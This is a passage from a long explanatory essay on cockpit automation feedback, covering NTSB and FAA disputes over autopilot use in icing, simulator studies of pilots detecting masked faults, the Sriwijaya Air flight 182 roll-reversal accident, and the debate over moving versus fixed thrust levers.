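The FAA disagreed, and on 12 January 2001 the NTSB closed the recommendation with the label "Unacceptable Action". Defense Daily's *FAA, NTSB remain at odds over turboprop icing needs* reports that the FAA considered using the autopilot in ice to be sometimes warranted. An airline pilot quoted in AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* defended its use, saying that crews in icing conditions can be extremely busy and the autopilot is there to relieve them.

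Hand-flying gives the pilot the feel of the controls, but it takes attention away from the instruments. Airspeed is the most important instrument reading when ice is raising the speed at which the wing stalls.

On 2 January 2006, an American Eagle Saab 340 was climbing out of San Luis Obispo, California, with the autopilot holding a fixed rate of climb. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), ice was reducing the aircraft's performance, and the engines were not producing enough power to hold both the climb rate and the speed. The autopilot kept the climb rate by slowly raising the nose, probably too slowly for the pilots to feel, and the speed fell.

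About 26 seconds before the stall, the aircraft began to roll slightly against its ailerons, and the autopilot stopped the roll with more aileron. The aircraft stalled at 130 knots, rolled 86 degrees left and then 140 degrees right, and lost about 5,000 feet before the captain recovered. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB argued that a pilot flying by hand would have had to keep pulling back or trimming to hold the climb, and would have been watching the flight instruments continuously.

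The new recommendation asked for hand-flying in ice "except during intermittent periods of high workload". In late 2009, AIN reported that the FAA still had no general rule. The FAA had banned autopilot use in ice on one type, the single-engine Cessna Caravan, in March 2006. In a circular that it later cancelled, it had also advised pilots to consider disconnecting the autopilot from time to time in ice and flying by hand, which lets them feel the force that the servo normally carries. Pilots too busy for that were to watch for abnormal trim, trim rate or attitude, which relies on their seeing the drift.

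According to AviationPros' *FAA, NTSB Feud Over Icing Safety for Turboprops*, the NTSB also issued a safety alert urging pilots to turn off the autopilot in ice or limit its use.

### Controllers and monitors in the laboratory

The NTSB expected pilots to detect a growing problem better with their hands on the controls, while the FAA valued the attention that an autopilot frees. Psychologists had been comparing manual and automatic control since the 1970s, with mixed results, and van den Eijkel reviews their experiments.

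Ephrath and Young (1981) describe a task in which people used a control to keep an error on a screen close to zero, until the way the system responded suddenly changed. People who controlled the system noticed the change in about one second, while those who only watched took three to five times as long. A third group moved a control that they believed worked, but the screen was replaying someone else's run. They took about 50 per cent longer than the real controllers, which suggests that the 
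real controllers' advantage came partly from feeling how the system responded to their movements.

The same researchers later got the opposite result in a mock-up of a Boeing cockpit, where pilots detected the fault sooner when monitoring the autopilot than when flying by hand. They flew an instrument approach from 12 miles out with the autopilot controlling both axes, one or neither. The fault was a slow drift off course, which in the lateral case reached about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds. Every fault that pilots missed was in an axis they were flying by hand, and detection took longer as workload rose.

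In one experiment, Wickens and Kessel (1979) found that people detected changes faster when controlling by hand but more accurately when monitoring. (Kessel and Wickens again found active controllers faster in 1982.) Wickens and Kessel explained the cockpit result by noting that a slow drift in the guidance does not change how the aircraft responds to the controls, so the pilot cannot feel it. The pilot has to see the drift on an instrument, and a pilot who is only monitoring has more attention to spare for instruments.

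On this account, the advantage of flying manually depends on whether the fault changes the control inputs the pilot has to make. A failing engine and accumulating ice both change them, but gradually, over a minute or more, whereas the laboratory systems changed all at once.

Slow faults are hard to deal with. Beringer and Harris (1999) gave pilots various faults in a Piper Malibu's autopilot, and the hardest was a gentle pitch drift, which three pilots never diagnosed. Pilots who disconnected the autopilot immediately took about 18 seconds on average, and those who overrode it by hand took about 46. Seven pilots described a policy of flying through mild failures and disconnecting for severe ones. This policy fails when a fault is masked, because the fault looks mild until the autopilot runs out of authority.

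### Twenty pilots in a Delft simulator

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested an autopilot that hides a fault by working correctly, which none of the earlier experiments had done. It is based on the experiment in van den Eijkel's thesis. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft, in a simulator that moves on six legs. The researchers added back-driven controls to the model so that the pilots could see and feel what the autopilot was doing.

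Each pilot faced two faults, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. One was the slow left-engine failure that ended in a spin if the pilot did nothing. In the other, ice made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise. The autopilot held the nose down by moving the column forward until, after 92 seconds, the column could go no further and the aircraft was about to stall. Both faults began in level flight, so the drift wasn't mixed with control movements for a turn, as it was on the Comair flight.

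The researchers told the pilots that the study was about the simulation's realism. They asked the pilots to talk as if a copilot were present and to call out anything odd. They also mixed in four other flights, two of them with no fault. Detection time ran from the start of the fault to the pilot's first remark about it.

| Fault and type of flight | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
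| Engine failure, autopilot | 20.40 s | 20.5 s | 9.19 s | 9–39 s |
| Engine failure, by hand | 20.75 s | 21 s | 7.62 s | 8–42 s |
| Icing, autopilot | 77.70 s | 79.5 s | 15.00 s | 52–95 s |
| Icing, by hand | 69.80 s | 74 s | 15.10 s | 37–92 s |

(The published table has the medians in the column headed SD. The standard deviations here come from the thesis.)

For the engine failure, flying by hand made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.888). For icing, pilots flying by hand were about eight seconds faster on average (*p* = 0.058), a gap that would be matched or exceeded about 6 times in 100 if the type of flight made no difference. The researchers had set their threshold at 0.05 but leniently called anything below 0.06 "marginally significant".

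However, the averages may understate the difference. Pilots who missed every earlier sign of icing discovered it when the aircraft stalled, so the stall capped the detection times. Eight pilots didn't notice the icing until the stall when using the autopilot, compared with two when flying by hand.

### What the pilots noticed first

When the aircraft iced up on autopilot, 12 of the 20 pilots first noticed a problem from the column's movement. The other eight noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, although the column had moved all the way forward by then.

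Most of the difference lay in where the pilots had their hands.

| Icing on autopilot | Noticed the column moving | Noticed at the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the column | 11 | 2 |
| Hands off | 1 | 6 |

The median detection time was 69 seconds for pilots with their hands on the column and 92 seconds for the rest (*p* = 0.008). This agrees with the NTSB's suggestion that a light grip might have helped the Comair crew.

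But the pilots chose whether to hold the column. Those who did may have been more careful monitors, and might have noticed the problem sooner even without holding it. Some were following their airline's policy for low altitudes, which makes temperament a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. An experiment would have to assign pilots at random to hold the column or not to settle the question.

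In the engine failure, about as many pilots had their hands on the column (13 in the paper, 12 in the thesis), but none named its movement as the first cue. Thirteen of the 20 first noticed a drop in manifold pressure, a gauge reading that falls as a piston engine loses power. Five first noticed the airspeed and two the aircraft's movement.

The timing explains much of this. The gauge fell to its minimum in about 14 seconds, and the average pilot spoke up at 20 seconds, when the control had turned only about 10 of its eventual 30 degrees. The autopilot also only partly masked this fault. It had no control of the rudder, so the aircraft still yawed, and the pilots were setting the throttles themselves, which gave them a reason to watch the speed. The icing flights had neither a gauge that showed the fault nor a trim indicator, so the column was the only early cue. The comparison suggests that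 pilots use control movement when they have no clearer cue.

Van den Eijkel and colleagues take the icing result as support for back-driven controls. The support is reasonable but indirect, because every autopilot flight in the experiment had a moving column and nobody measured how the same pilots would have done with a still one. The 12 who credited the column might otherwise have noticed another cue before the stall, although the eight who missed its movement did not.

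The pilots were also flying alone in an unfamiliar cockpit and had been told to report anomalies. An airline crew several hours into a routine flight would probably be less alert.

The pilots correctly detected a disturbance from the column but could not identify its cause from that cue alone. Many diagnosed a runaway trim motor, a jammed elevator or a shift in the load, and only six named icing as a plausible cause. All of these can require forward column. One pilot found it suspicious that everything was "hyper-stable" and yet there was "some forward autopilot input, which was weird". The autopilot kept everything else steady, which made the column's drift easier to see.

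### Corrections that pilots do not notice making

In the hand-flown icing flights, all 20 pilots reported that the first cue was having to trim the nose down repeatedly. Most of them behaved as Norman's copilot would have, but two did not notice the problem until the aircraft began to stall. Those two had been holding or trimming the nose down for about a minute and a half, and the researchers think they did so subconsciously.

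A pilot holding an altitude by hand is also a feedback controller. Small corrections are routine, so a pilot can make them without wondering why they all go the same way. The pilot's corrections then mask the fault just as the autopilot's do, and nobody else is at the controls to point it out. Two pilots out of 20 are too few to give a reliable rate, and the subconscious correction is the researchers' interpretation of why they were late. The finding still weakens the NTSB's case for hand-flying, which depends on the pilot noticing the growing force.

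To check, some of the pilots who did notice stopped trimming, took their force off the column and watched what the aircraft did.

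## Reading the correction as the turn: Sriwijaya Air flight 182

In the Delft experiment the aircraft was supposed to be flying straight, so a pilot who saw the column drift had no manoeuvre to explain it. On Sriwijaya Air flight 182, the autopilot was already turning the aircraft right when uneven engine power began to push it left. Either the turn or the correction for uneven power could then put the control wheel right of centre, and the wheel's position didn't show which it was.

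The aircraft, a Boeing 737-500, left Jakarta on the afternoon of 9 January 2021 with the captain as pilot flying. About five minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 62 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report in November 2022, and AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces much of the analysis.

### How the right turn became a left bank

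As the aircraft climbed through 7,800 feet, the automation changed modes, and the autothrottle switched from holding climb power to adjusting thrust to hold a selected speed. Holding that speed took less power, so the autothrottle started to bring the thrust levers back.

The left lever moved, but the right one stuck. The investigators attributed this to friction or binding in the right lever's mechanical linkage. A switch in that linkage opens under high resistance so that a pilot can override the servo by hand. A sticking cable can open the same switch, which stops the servo from moving the lever. The autothrottle kept pulling back the left lever alone to achieve the required thrust reduction.

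The table combines the investigators' figures with lever angles and engine speeds from the accident summary *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*. Engine speeds are percentages of a reference fan speed. The right lever stayed at about 46 degrees throughout, and the right engine at about 92 per cent.

| Time (UTC) | Left lever | Left engine speed | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | 47.5° | 92.3% | about 20° right |
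| 07:39:19 | 35° | 81.5% | 15° right |
| 07:39:40 | 22° | 67.5% | 15° right |
| 07:39:48 | 17.6° | 59.3% | level |
| 07:39:54 | 13° | 49% | 7° left |
| 07:40:03 | 9.3° | 35.1% | 37° left |

The first officer had asked air traffic control for a right turn to a heading of 075 degrees to avoid bad weather. The aircraft reached 046 degrees and then began turning back to the left.

The wheel was about 19 degrees right at 07:39:40 and 19.2 degrees right at 07:39:59, although the bank had gone from 15 degrees right to 24 degrees left in between. A pilot watching for a drifting wheel would have had little to see in those 19 seconds. The autopilot had apparently run out of control authority. At 07:39:40 the right aileron was 5.8 degrees up, and the investigators put the limit of the autopilot's command at 5.75 degrees. In terms of the roll equation, the disturbance kept growing after the wheel angle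 opposing it had reached its limit.

A "bank angle" alarm sounded at 07:40:03. The controller had just cleared the flight to a higher altitude, and the investigators think the captain was probably looking at the panel where he would enter the new altitude. Two seconds after the alarm, he pressed the trim switch on his control wheel, which disconnected the autopilot. For the next four seconds, the wheel was turned between 10 and 18 degrees to the left.

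Disconnecting the autopilot had already removed the correction, and the left wheel input now added to the roll. The bank passed 45 degrees. The captain then turned the wheel as far as 33 degrees right, but the left engine was close to idle and the right one was still at climb power. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme interprets the flight data as showing that the aircraft was by then banked about 90 degrees left and was not rolling back (*SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy*, Satcom Guru, 2022). Nobody moved the right thrust lever to idle until about nine seconds after the autothrottle disconnected. The recording ended about eight seconds later.

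### The investigators' hypothesis

Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* quotes the six contributing factors listed in the final report. According to one of them, the aircraft was rolling left while the wheel was deflected right, and this, with inadequate monitoring of the attitude display, "might have created assumption that the aircraft was rolling excessively to the right". If so, the captain's left input would have been an attempt to level the wings.

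The investigators also think the wheel may have misled the crew before the alarm. Because it was turned right, the pilots could have assumed the commanded turn was going normally. After the alarm, the same position could have suggested the turn had gone too far.

Much of this reasoning would have been correct. The wheel had moved, the autopilot had moved it, and the autopilot was still trying to reach the selected heading. The error was assuming that the aircraft had responded. A pilot who went from thinking "we are turning right" to "we are turning right too steeply" would still be making that assumption, with only a different estimate of how steep the turn was.

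The investigators say that a wheel still held over in an established turn should have warned the crew. The crew also had time to check, as seventeen seconds passed between two of the first officer's routine callouts while the bank went from right to left. The investigators couldn't establish what either pilot was doing then. Other pilots who flew the sequence in a simulator in Jakarta noticed the deviation.

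The hypothesis fits the direction of the captain's input and the position of his hand. The trim switch is on the wheel, so he could have felt the deflection as he pressed it, but only briefly, because the wheel moved back towards centre when the autopilot disengaged.

There is almost no direct evidence of what the captain believed. According to the report, as quoted by Satcom Guru, the voice recorder picked him up only when he spoke loudly enough to reach the first officer's headset microphone. A 400-hertz tone drowned out everything on the cockpit's area microphone.

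He also had reasons besides the wheel to think the aircraft was banked right. He had most likely selected the right turn himself, and the aircraft had begun it normally. He may not have felt the aircraft then roll left. Between 07:39:40 and the alarm, it rolled through 52 degrees in 23 seconds, an average of 2.3 degrees per second. *In-flight Spatial Disorientation Induces Roll Reversal Errors when Using the Attitude Indicator* (Landman, Davies and colleagues, 2019) cites a threshold of 4 degrees per second for feeling a roll.

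Startle is another possible explanation. The FAA's Jeffery Schroeder suspected in *UPRT Preliminary Thoughts on Sriwijaya 182* (2021) that surprise and startle interfered with the recovery, though he was giving a personal view a year before the final report came out. The investigators also thought the captain could have been startled. Startle can explain why a pilot acts before looking, but not why the captain turned left, unless he was guessing or already believed that the aircraft was banked right.

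### Wrong-way inputs in experiments

Researchers call a bank input in the wrong direction a roll reversal error, and the usual attitude display can easily lead to one. A fixed symbol in the centre represents the aircraft, and a moving line behind it represents the horizon. When the aircraft banks left, the line tilts right, as the real horizon does through the windscreen. A pilot who mistakes the line for the aircraft sees a right bank and rolls left to correct it, which makes the actual left bank steeper.

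Landman, Groen and colleagues tested whether expectation encourages this mistake (*Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots*, 2020). They put 20 nonpilots in a simulator that didn't move. The participants flew a winding route using only the outside view. In the middle of a turn the view went black, and two seconds later an attitude display appeared. The participants had to level the wings immediately.

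In most runs the display matched the turn participants had been flying. In two runs it showed a bank in the opposite direction, and participants turned the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent in a separate session where they had flown no turn beforehand. In two more runs the display showed level wings, which needed no correction, but in 30 per cent of these runs participants still corrected for the bank they expected. Some had evidently acted without reading the display. The much higher error rate with an opposite bank suggests that others looked at the display and misread it.

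In the 2019 experiment, forty nonpilots wore blindfolds in a light aircraft while a pilot banked it, then took off the blindfolds and used the display to level the wings. When the pilot had rolled to a 10-degree bank, too slowly for them to feel, 23 per cent turned the wrong way. When the pilot had rolled slowly to 20 degrees and then quickly back to 10, which made the aircraft seem to be banking to the other side, 58 per cent turned the wrong way.

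The wrong inputs in that run came after 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for the correct ones. When the pilot rolled all the way back to level, 63 per cent of participants made an unnecessary input. Landman and colleagues concluded that participants had responded to what they felt and neglected the display.

Airline pilots do better, but they still make mistakes. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) tested 18 of them in conditions closer to those of flight 182. The autopilot flew a moving simulator while the pilot worked on a tablet. An autopilot-disconnect alert then sounded, the pilot took hold of a control column, and the display came on showing 30 degrees of bank.

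The pilots turned the wrong way in 6.9 per cent of runs without any motion beforehand and in 19.4 per cent after a misleading roll. When the display showed level wings after such a roll, none made an error, so these pilots were reading the display but sometimes misread it. Flight hours made no significant difference.

The error rate on each pilot's first misleading run is probably the most relevant to an accident, because pilots get no practice runs before a real upset. On that first run, seven of the 18 pilots (38.9 per cent) turned the wrong way. However, they had been told to react immediately, and an airline pilot in flight has no such instruction.

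None of the three experiments used a deflected control as the misleading cue. A false expectation was enough to produce the error, so the captain could have turned left even if he never noticed the wheel. Roll reversals have also occurred in accidents without a stuck thrust lever. Van den Hoed and colleagues name Flash Airlines flight 604, Kenya Airways flight 507 and Crossair flight 498.

The captain's error lasted longer than most of those in the experiments. In flight, participants' wrong inputs after a misleading roll lasted 0.9 seconds on average, although one participant remained confused for almost five seconds. Four seconds of left wheel suggests that the captain acted on a belief without checking it against the display, or misread the display when checking. The wheel may have helped to create that belief, but the selected turn is the simpler explanation, and the evidence doesn't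 support a claim much stronger than the investigators' "might".

### The same captain in March 2020

A roughly comparable event happened on an earlier flight, on 15 March 2020, when the same captain was in command of the same aircraft but a different pilot was flying. The right thrust lever stopped while the left one kept moving back, and according to FlightGlobal (2022), the aircraft rolled 41 degrees to the left.

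The first officer on that flight told investigators that he had selected a right turn and noticed the aircraft wasn't turning. He told the captain, disconnected the autopilot and turned by hand. Moments later the captain realised that the thrust was uneven and the left lever was at idle. They matched the levers and flew on. Flight data from around the time the autothrottle first disconnected show the wheel between 15 and 36 degrees right, the correct direction.

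In March the first officer had just asked for a turn and was waiting for it to start, so it was easy to notice that it hadn't. In January the turn started normally and faded later, when the crew had less reason to check it. The autopilot had probably been holding the wheel right in March as well, so a wheel in that position doesn't always lead to a wrong-way input. But the March evidence is one pilot's recollection of one flight, and a different person was at the controls.

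The investigators could not find out how the captain had diagnosed the problem. Neither pilot reported it, so the event gave the mechanics no reason to examine the right lever's linkage.

### Why the thrust monitor acted late

Uneven thrust from a stuck lever was a known danger. Schroeder lists two earlier crashes with no survivors, a China Southern 737 in 1992 and a TAROM Airbus A310 in 1995. In November 2000 the FAA ordered operators of older 737s to fit improved autothrottle computers, and the accident aircraft had one with a *cruise thrust split monitor*.

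The monitor disconnects the autothrottle when the engines' calculated thrust differs and the autopilot is making a large roll correction at the same time. The correction counts as large when the spoilers on the wing are at an angle of at least 2.5 degrees. The wing flaps must also be nearly or fully retracted, and the autothrottle must not be in its takeoff or go-around mode. The monitor thus uses the autopilot's correction as evidence of a fault, and the pilots needed to make the same inference from the wheel.

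At 07:39:40 the conditions for the autothrottle to disconnect were met. The recorder did not store the spoiler angle, but Boeing calculated from the wheel position that it should have been 3.7 degrees. The autothrottle stayed on for another 30 seconds and disconnected at 07:40:10, after the captain had finally turned the wheel right and moved the spoilers further than the autopilot could.

This timing led the investigators to suspect that the computer was receiving a spoiler angle that was too low. A faulty computer was unlikely, because the autothrottle had also disconnected only when the wheel went past the autopilot's limit on the March flight, when the aircraft had a different autothrottle computer. The investigators couldn't determine whether the cause was a badly adjusted sensor, a badly adjusted actuator or a damaged linkage. The airline had never checked the sensor's adjustment, because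 nothing had happened that required a check.

Lemme argues that if the monitor had worked on time, the autopilot would still have had some authority left and the crew would not have lost control. The aileron figures suggest the margin would have been very small. But the left lever would have stopped at about 22 degrees instead of continuing to idle, so the push to the left would have stopped growing soon afterwards.

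### The levers between the pilots

The thrust levers gave the crew a second moving cue and, unlike the wheel, showed the source of the problem. They were about 24 degrees apart when the monitor should have acted and 37 degrees apart when the alarm sounded.

Flight data showed seven earlier flights on which the levers had split. In interviews, none of the pilots said they had noticed the levers before something else drew their attention. On 7 January, two days before the accident, the first thing the crew noticed was that fuel was draining unevenly from the tanks. The investigators had pilots repeat the accident sequence in simulators in Jakarta and Las Vegas, and those pilots also missed the split until they scanned the engine instruments.

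The investigators suggest that pilots may not watch the levers in this part of the climb because they don't expect to change power. The left lever also moved slowly, taking 83 seconds to travel 38 degrees, or just under half a degree per second, which is close to the speed of the control in the Delft engine failure. Some backward movement was normal because the aircraft needed less thrust. The abnormal sign was that the right lever stayed still, which is hard to notice without comparing the two.

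### If the wheel had stayed centred

With a passive control, the captain would not have felt a deflection to the right. But he would still have expected a right turn, and the laboratory participants made their errors without a deflected control to mislead them. The autopilot would have reached the same limit, and disconnecting it would have removed the same correction.

A centred wheel would have hidden one of the few early signs that the autopilot was struggling, and signs of this kind alerted most pilots in the Delft icing flights. But the crew of flight 182 gave no indication of using the wheel as a warning, so a centred wheel would probably have done them no harm. It might even have helped, if the wheel's deflection really did reassure them. This doesn't make a centred wheel the better design for crews who do notice a held deflection.

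A simulator study could separate the wheel's effect from the effect of expecting a turn. Pilots would fly the same fading right turn, half with a back-driven wheel and half with a centred one, and researchers would count how many in each group turned left after the alarm.

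## Thrust levers that move with the automation and thrust levers that stay fixed

Dutch researchers ran a comparison of this kind with thrust levers because manufacturers and airlines were already arguing about them. When the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, it was the only transport aircraft whose automation changed engine power without moving the pilots' levers.

Boeing used this difference as a selling point. In a press release from the Farnborough Air Show, Boeing (2000) quoted its 777 chief pilot, Frank Santoni, as saying of the company's controls that "there's no question how our planes are responding". Boeing listed back-driven throttles among the features that keep pilots informed. It argued that people do complicated tasks better when they get cues through several senses, especially under stress, but did not name the research behind this claim.

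Airbus had already objected that a moving lever may mislead because its position indicates only the thrust that the automation has commanded, according to an FAA human factors team that reviewed highly automated airliners (1996). Santoni's remark equates this command with the engines' response. The two differed on a British Airways 777 approaching Heathrow in January 2008, when the autothrottle advanced the levers but ice in the fuel system starved the engines of fuel, and the aircraft landed short of the runway.

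Boeing's thrust levers, unlike the 777's column, would have to move even if pilots learned nothing from them. A contributor to *FBW Yoke Sensitiviy*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, says the thrust command passes through the lever on every Boeing with electronically controlled engines, as it does on the 737.

### A hand on the levers

In *Thrust levers*, another PPRuNe discussion, an airline pilot explains that on an approach with moving levers, the pilot flying normally rests a hand on them. If the headwind drops and the aircraft slows, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward, and the pilot's hand moves with them. The pilot can feel the thrust change the autothrottle is commanding and can push or pull the levers to override it. One contributor, who used to fly the Embraer 170, did this so often on approaches that the mode annunciator showed an override more often than not.

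On the A320, the pilot brings the levers back to the climb position soon after takeoff and normally leaves them there until landing. This position is one of several detents, notches that the levers click into (*Airbus Thrust Levers*, reply to rich49). FlyByWire, a project that recreates the A320 for flight simulators, says the engine controller won't let thrust exceed the limit set by the lever's position. With the levers at climb, the autothrust can use any power from idle to climb power, and a pilot whose hand is resting on the levers feels no difference.

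The designs also differ in what happens to thrust when the automation disconnects. A moving lever is already where the autothrottle last put it, so the thrust stays the same. An A320's levers may be at the climb setting while its engines are near idle, and the thrust that follows depends on how the autothrust disconnects.

| How the automation comes off | Where the levers are | What the thrust does |
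|---|---|---|
| Moving levers, pilot disconnects | Where the autothrottle left them | Stays the same |
| Fixed levers, pilot matches them to the current thrust, then disconnects | At the matching position | Stays the same |
| Fixed levers, pilot presses the buttons on the levers without matching them | At climb | Rises to climb power |
| Fixed levers, autothrust fails | At climb | Freezes until the pilot moves the levers |

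To match the levers, the pilot pulls them back until a small marker on each engine gauge, which shows the lever's setting, lines up with the actual thrust. If the fans are turning at 55 per cent on an approach and climb power is 85 per cent, a pilot who skips the matching adds 30 percentage points of fan speed while trying to slow down and land. After a failure, the frozen thrust may soon be wrong for the speed, so a caution light flashes and a chime sounds every five seconds until the pilot acts.

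### Does movement reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere?

Supporters of moving levers say that pilots can notice the movement while looking elsewhere, that it comes early, and that it confirms the automation has accepted a command.

The FAA team's findings lend some support to the claim about attention. The team reported that crews tend to detect unexpected automation behaviour from a deviation in speed or flight path, or from an unexpected control movement, rather than from displays of what the automation is doing, even though those displays already contain the information. It also found that crews can easily miss a mode change unless someone is looking at the annunciator when it happens, and often nobody is looking when the autopilot is on.

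On the A320, Airbus had replaced the feel of the levers largely with things to look at, including a speed trend symbol and fuller engine displays. A pilot reading a chart would miss all of them. (Airbus also added automatic protection against flying too slowly and, on some aircraft, a spoken low-energy warning, neither of which needs the pilot's eyes.)

But the FAA's observation groups control movement with deviations in speed and path, so it doesn't show how often a control alerted the crew. A lever can only alert a pilot who sees it or has a hand on it, and even then the movement may look routine. On the seven earlier flights when the Sriwijaya aircraft's levers split, no pilot reported noticing the levers first. A post by xetroV, in *Turkish airliner crashes at Schiphol*, repeats an instructor's story of a similar failure in a simulator. One lever advanced to 80 per cent power while the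 other stayed at idle, and the autopilot kept turning the wheel further to stay on course. The crew were busy with a checklist and noticed neither the levers nor the wheel for 45 seconds or more.

*The Future Flight Deck*, a 1995 discussion paper from the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators and the Royal Aeronautical Society, makes a more modest case for moving levers. Its working group, mostly pilots, wanted vital information to reach pilots through more than one channel, and found moving levers "intuitive". On this view, the levers are useful if they help pilots notice some of what they miss by eye, even if they aren't a reliable alarm.

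Moving levers signal a change before the thrust or airspeed has changed, and so do the A320's gauges. One Airbus pilot in *Thrust levers* watches for a blue arc that appears on the gauge when the autothrust commands a change, and then for the fan speed to follow. If he is looking at the gauge, he learns of the command as early as a Boeing pilot does and can also see the engine's response beside it.

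### Eight pilots in a Dutch simulator

Folkerts and Jorna, at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, compared the two designs in *Pilot performance in automated cockpits* (1994). Eight recently licensed civil pilots flew both designs in a motion simulator. The researchers measured how many problems and failures the pilots correctly detected, how long detection took and how well the pilots knew what the thrust was. They also used questionnaires to ask the pilots which design they preferred.

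Pilots typically detected problems sooner with moving levers and were more certain of their thrust estimates. The moving levers also helped them anticipate certain malfunctions and deviations. The pilots preferred the moving levers after trying both designs for the first time.

Levers that stayed still when pilots expected them to move were a strong cue. Folkerts and Jorna suggested that the levers mainly gave pilots prompt feedback on their intended actions, and did less to alert them to unexpected events.

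This supports the claim that lever movement confirms a command, but weakens the claim that it alerts a pilot who is thinking about something else. A pilot who selects a higher speed expects the levers to move forward in the next second or two, and notices if they don't. The crew of flight 182 had no such reason to expect a power change, and nobody is known to have noticed that the right lever stayed still.

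An A320 pilot can make the same check by selecting a higher speed and looking for the blue arc. With moving levers, a pilot can do so without looking, which is an advantage, though a narrower one than Boeing advertised.

Eight pilots are enough to show a large difference in detection time, particularly because each flew both designs. A pilot who is quick with one design is likely to be quick with the other, so comparing each pilot's two results removes much of the variation between pilots.

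Eight pilots are too few to show how often pilots would miss a failure. If all eight had caught a particular fault, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31 per cent, because eight pilots who each had a 69 per cent chance of catching it would all succeed about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). A preference is easier to establish, but only if nearly all eight share it. If pilots in general had no preference, a split of seven to one or wider would turn up in about 7 per cent of experiments this size.

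The pilots' inexperience also matters, because it would favour the moving levers. They had probably learned on small aircraft, where the pilot sets the power by hand and the lever's position shows it, and they hadn't had months on an A320 to get used to reading thrust from the gauges. The experiment is good evidence about pilots meeting the two designs for the first time, but much weaker evidence about an A320 captain with 5,000 hours on the type.

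### The British Airways survey

In *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey*, Last and Alder (1991) collected the views of the airline's line pilots, who fly scheduled services. British Airways was one of the first airlines to fly the A320, and its crews had previously flown aircraft with various autothrottles.

According to *reply to stilton*, a forum post apparently by one of the survey's authors, the airline was considering buying the Airbus A330 and A340, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the Boeing 777. It wanted to know whether to insist that Airbus fit moving levers, or that the American manufacturers fit fixed ones.

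Last and Alder concluded that the A320's fixed levers were better for engaging the system and for selecting rated power (standard settings such as climb or takeoff power), which the pilot does by pushing the lever until it clicks. Moving levers were better for disengaging the system and for showing what it was doing. These are opinions, not measurements of performance, but they match how the two designs behave. For example, disconnecting is simple with moving levers because the lever is already in the right place.

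The conclusions also show that the best argument for the A320's levers, their detents, doesn't require the levers to stay fixed. The detents help when the pilot moves the lever, and they would work just as well if a motor moved it the rest of the time. British Airways proposed this combination for future aircraft, with levers that kept the A320's detents and moved between idle and climb power. In 2015, one contributor to the PPRuNe discussion suggested a similar design, with levers that would start to move when the aircraft entered its approach mode.

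According to the post, the airline decided that both existing systems were "more than adequate". It became a launch customer for the 777 without insisting on the hybrid, and asked for no change to the levers.

### What a motionless lever prevents

Airbus warned that moving thrust levers can give a false impression. A pilot whose speed is falling may feel the levers go forward and assume that the engines are responding. The A320's levers avoid this because they stay fixed when the automation changes thrust, and the pilot has to check the gauges instead.

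The fixed lever can also mislead because it stays at the climb setting while the engines may be at idle. Pilots have to learn to ignore this mismatch, but they have to remember it when they disconnect the autothrust, because the lever position then sets the thrust.

Another advantage of fixed levers, which Airbus doesn't mention in its objection, is that an autothrottle motor can't move them when the pilot doesn't want it to. A contributor who watched training in Boeing simulators saw pilots get into trouble because they forgot to disconnect the autothrottle when they abandoned a takeoff at low speed.

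*The human to engine interface*, on the pilots' website Code7700, describes a Gulfstream IV landing at Teterboro, New Jersey, in December 2004. The pilot had disengaged the autothrottle at 570 feet, but someone re-engaged it at 38 feet, probably by accident. As the aircraft slowed on the runway, the autothrottle pushed the levers forward to regain the approach speed. The crew didn't recognise what was happening, and the aircraft ran off the runway. On an A320, pulling the levers back to idle also limits the autothrust to idle, and no motor can push the levers forward again.

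### Learning to scan the gauges

The Airbus pilot who watches for the blue arc sees it as a benefit that fixed levers force him to keep up a good instrument scan. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022) similarly describes supervising the automation as "flying with your eyes", which means checking the displays to confirm that the aircraft is responding as selected. It also forbids pilots to override the autothrust by hand and requires them to disconnect it if it doesn't work as expected. Its advice also covers the older A300 and A310, whose levers move, so Airbus doesn't treat scanning as necessary only with fixed levers.

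Pilots can learn to scan their instruments, but they may not keep doing it when they are tired, busy or sure of what the automation is doing. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed on approach to Bangalore with its autothrust in an idle mode. The crew apparently assumed that the autothrust was holding their speed, which fell 27 knots below the target. Levers that moved with the autothrust would have been at idle under the pilot's hand, instead of in the climb position where the A320's levers stayed.

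That might not have saved them. In 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco got 31 knots too slow, with its levers at idle and its autothrottle in a mode that left them there. AOPA reports that the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would always step in if the speed fell too low. The levers' failure to advance should have been the kind of cue that worked in the Dutch simulator, but the crew called for a go-around only about four seconds before the aircraft hit a seawall. Three passengers died. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 also had moving levers at idle in 2009. A pilot who trusts the automation to act eventually, but not at any particular moment, may never notice that the levers haven't moved.

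These accidents show that crews with either design can stop watching the speed. The accidents were rare and the aircraft differed in much more than their levers, so we can't conclude from them which design is safer.

### After the 1996 report

The FAA team cited both the British Airways survey and the Dutch experiment but still found a "lack of credible data and consensus" on what makes feedback effective. It encountered strong opinions about the right balance of sight, sound and touch, and recommended research into when one sense can substitute for another.

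Thirty years later, the evidence on levers has hardly grown. The closest recent experiment is van den Eijkel and colleagues' test of a moving column, which did not compare it with a fixed one. A better lever study would use experienced crews from both kinds of aircraft, give them enough ordinary flying that they stop expecting a fault, and include some failures in which a lever wrongly moves and others in which it wrongly stays still.

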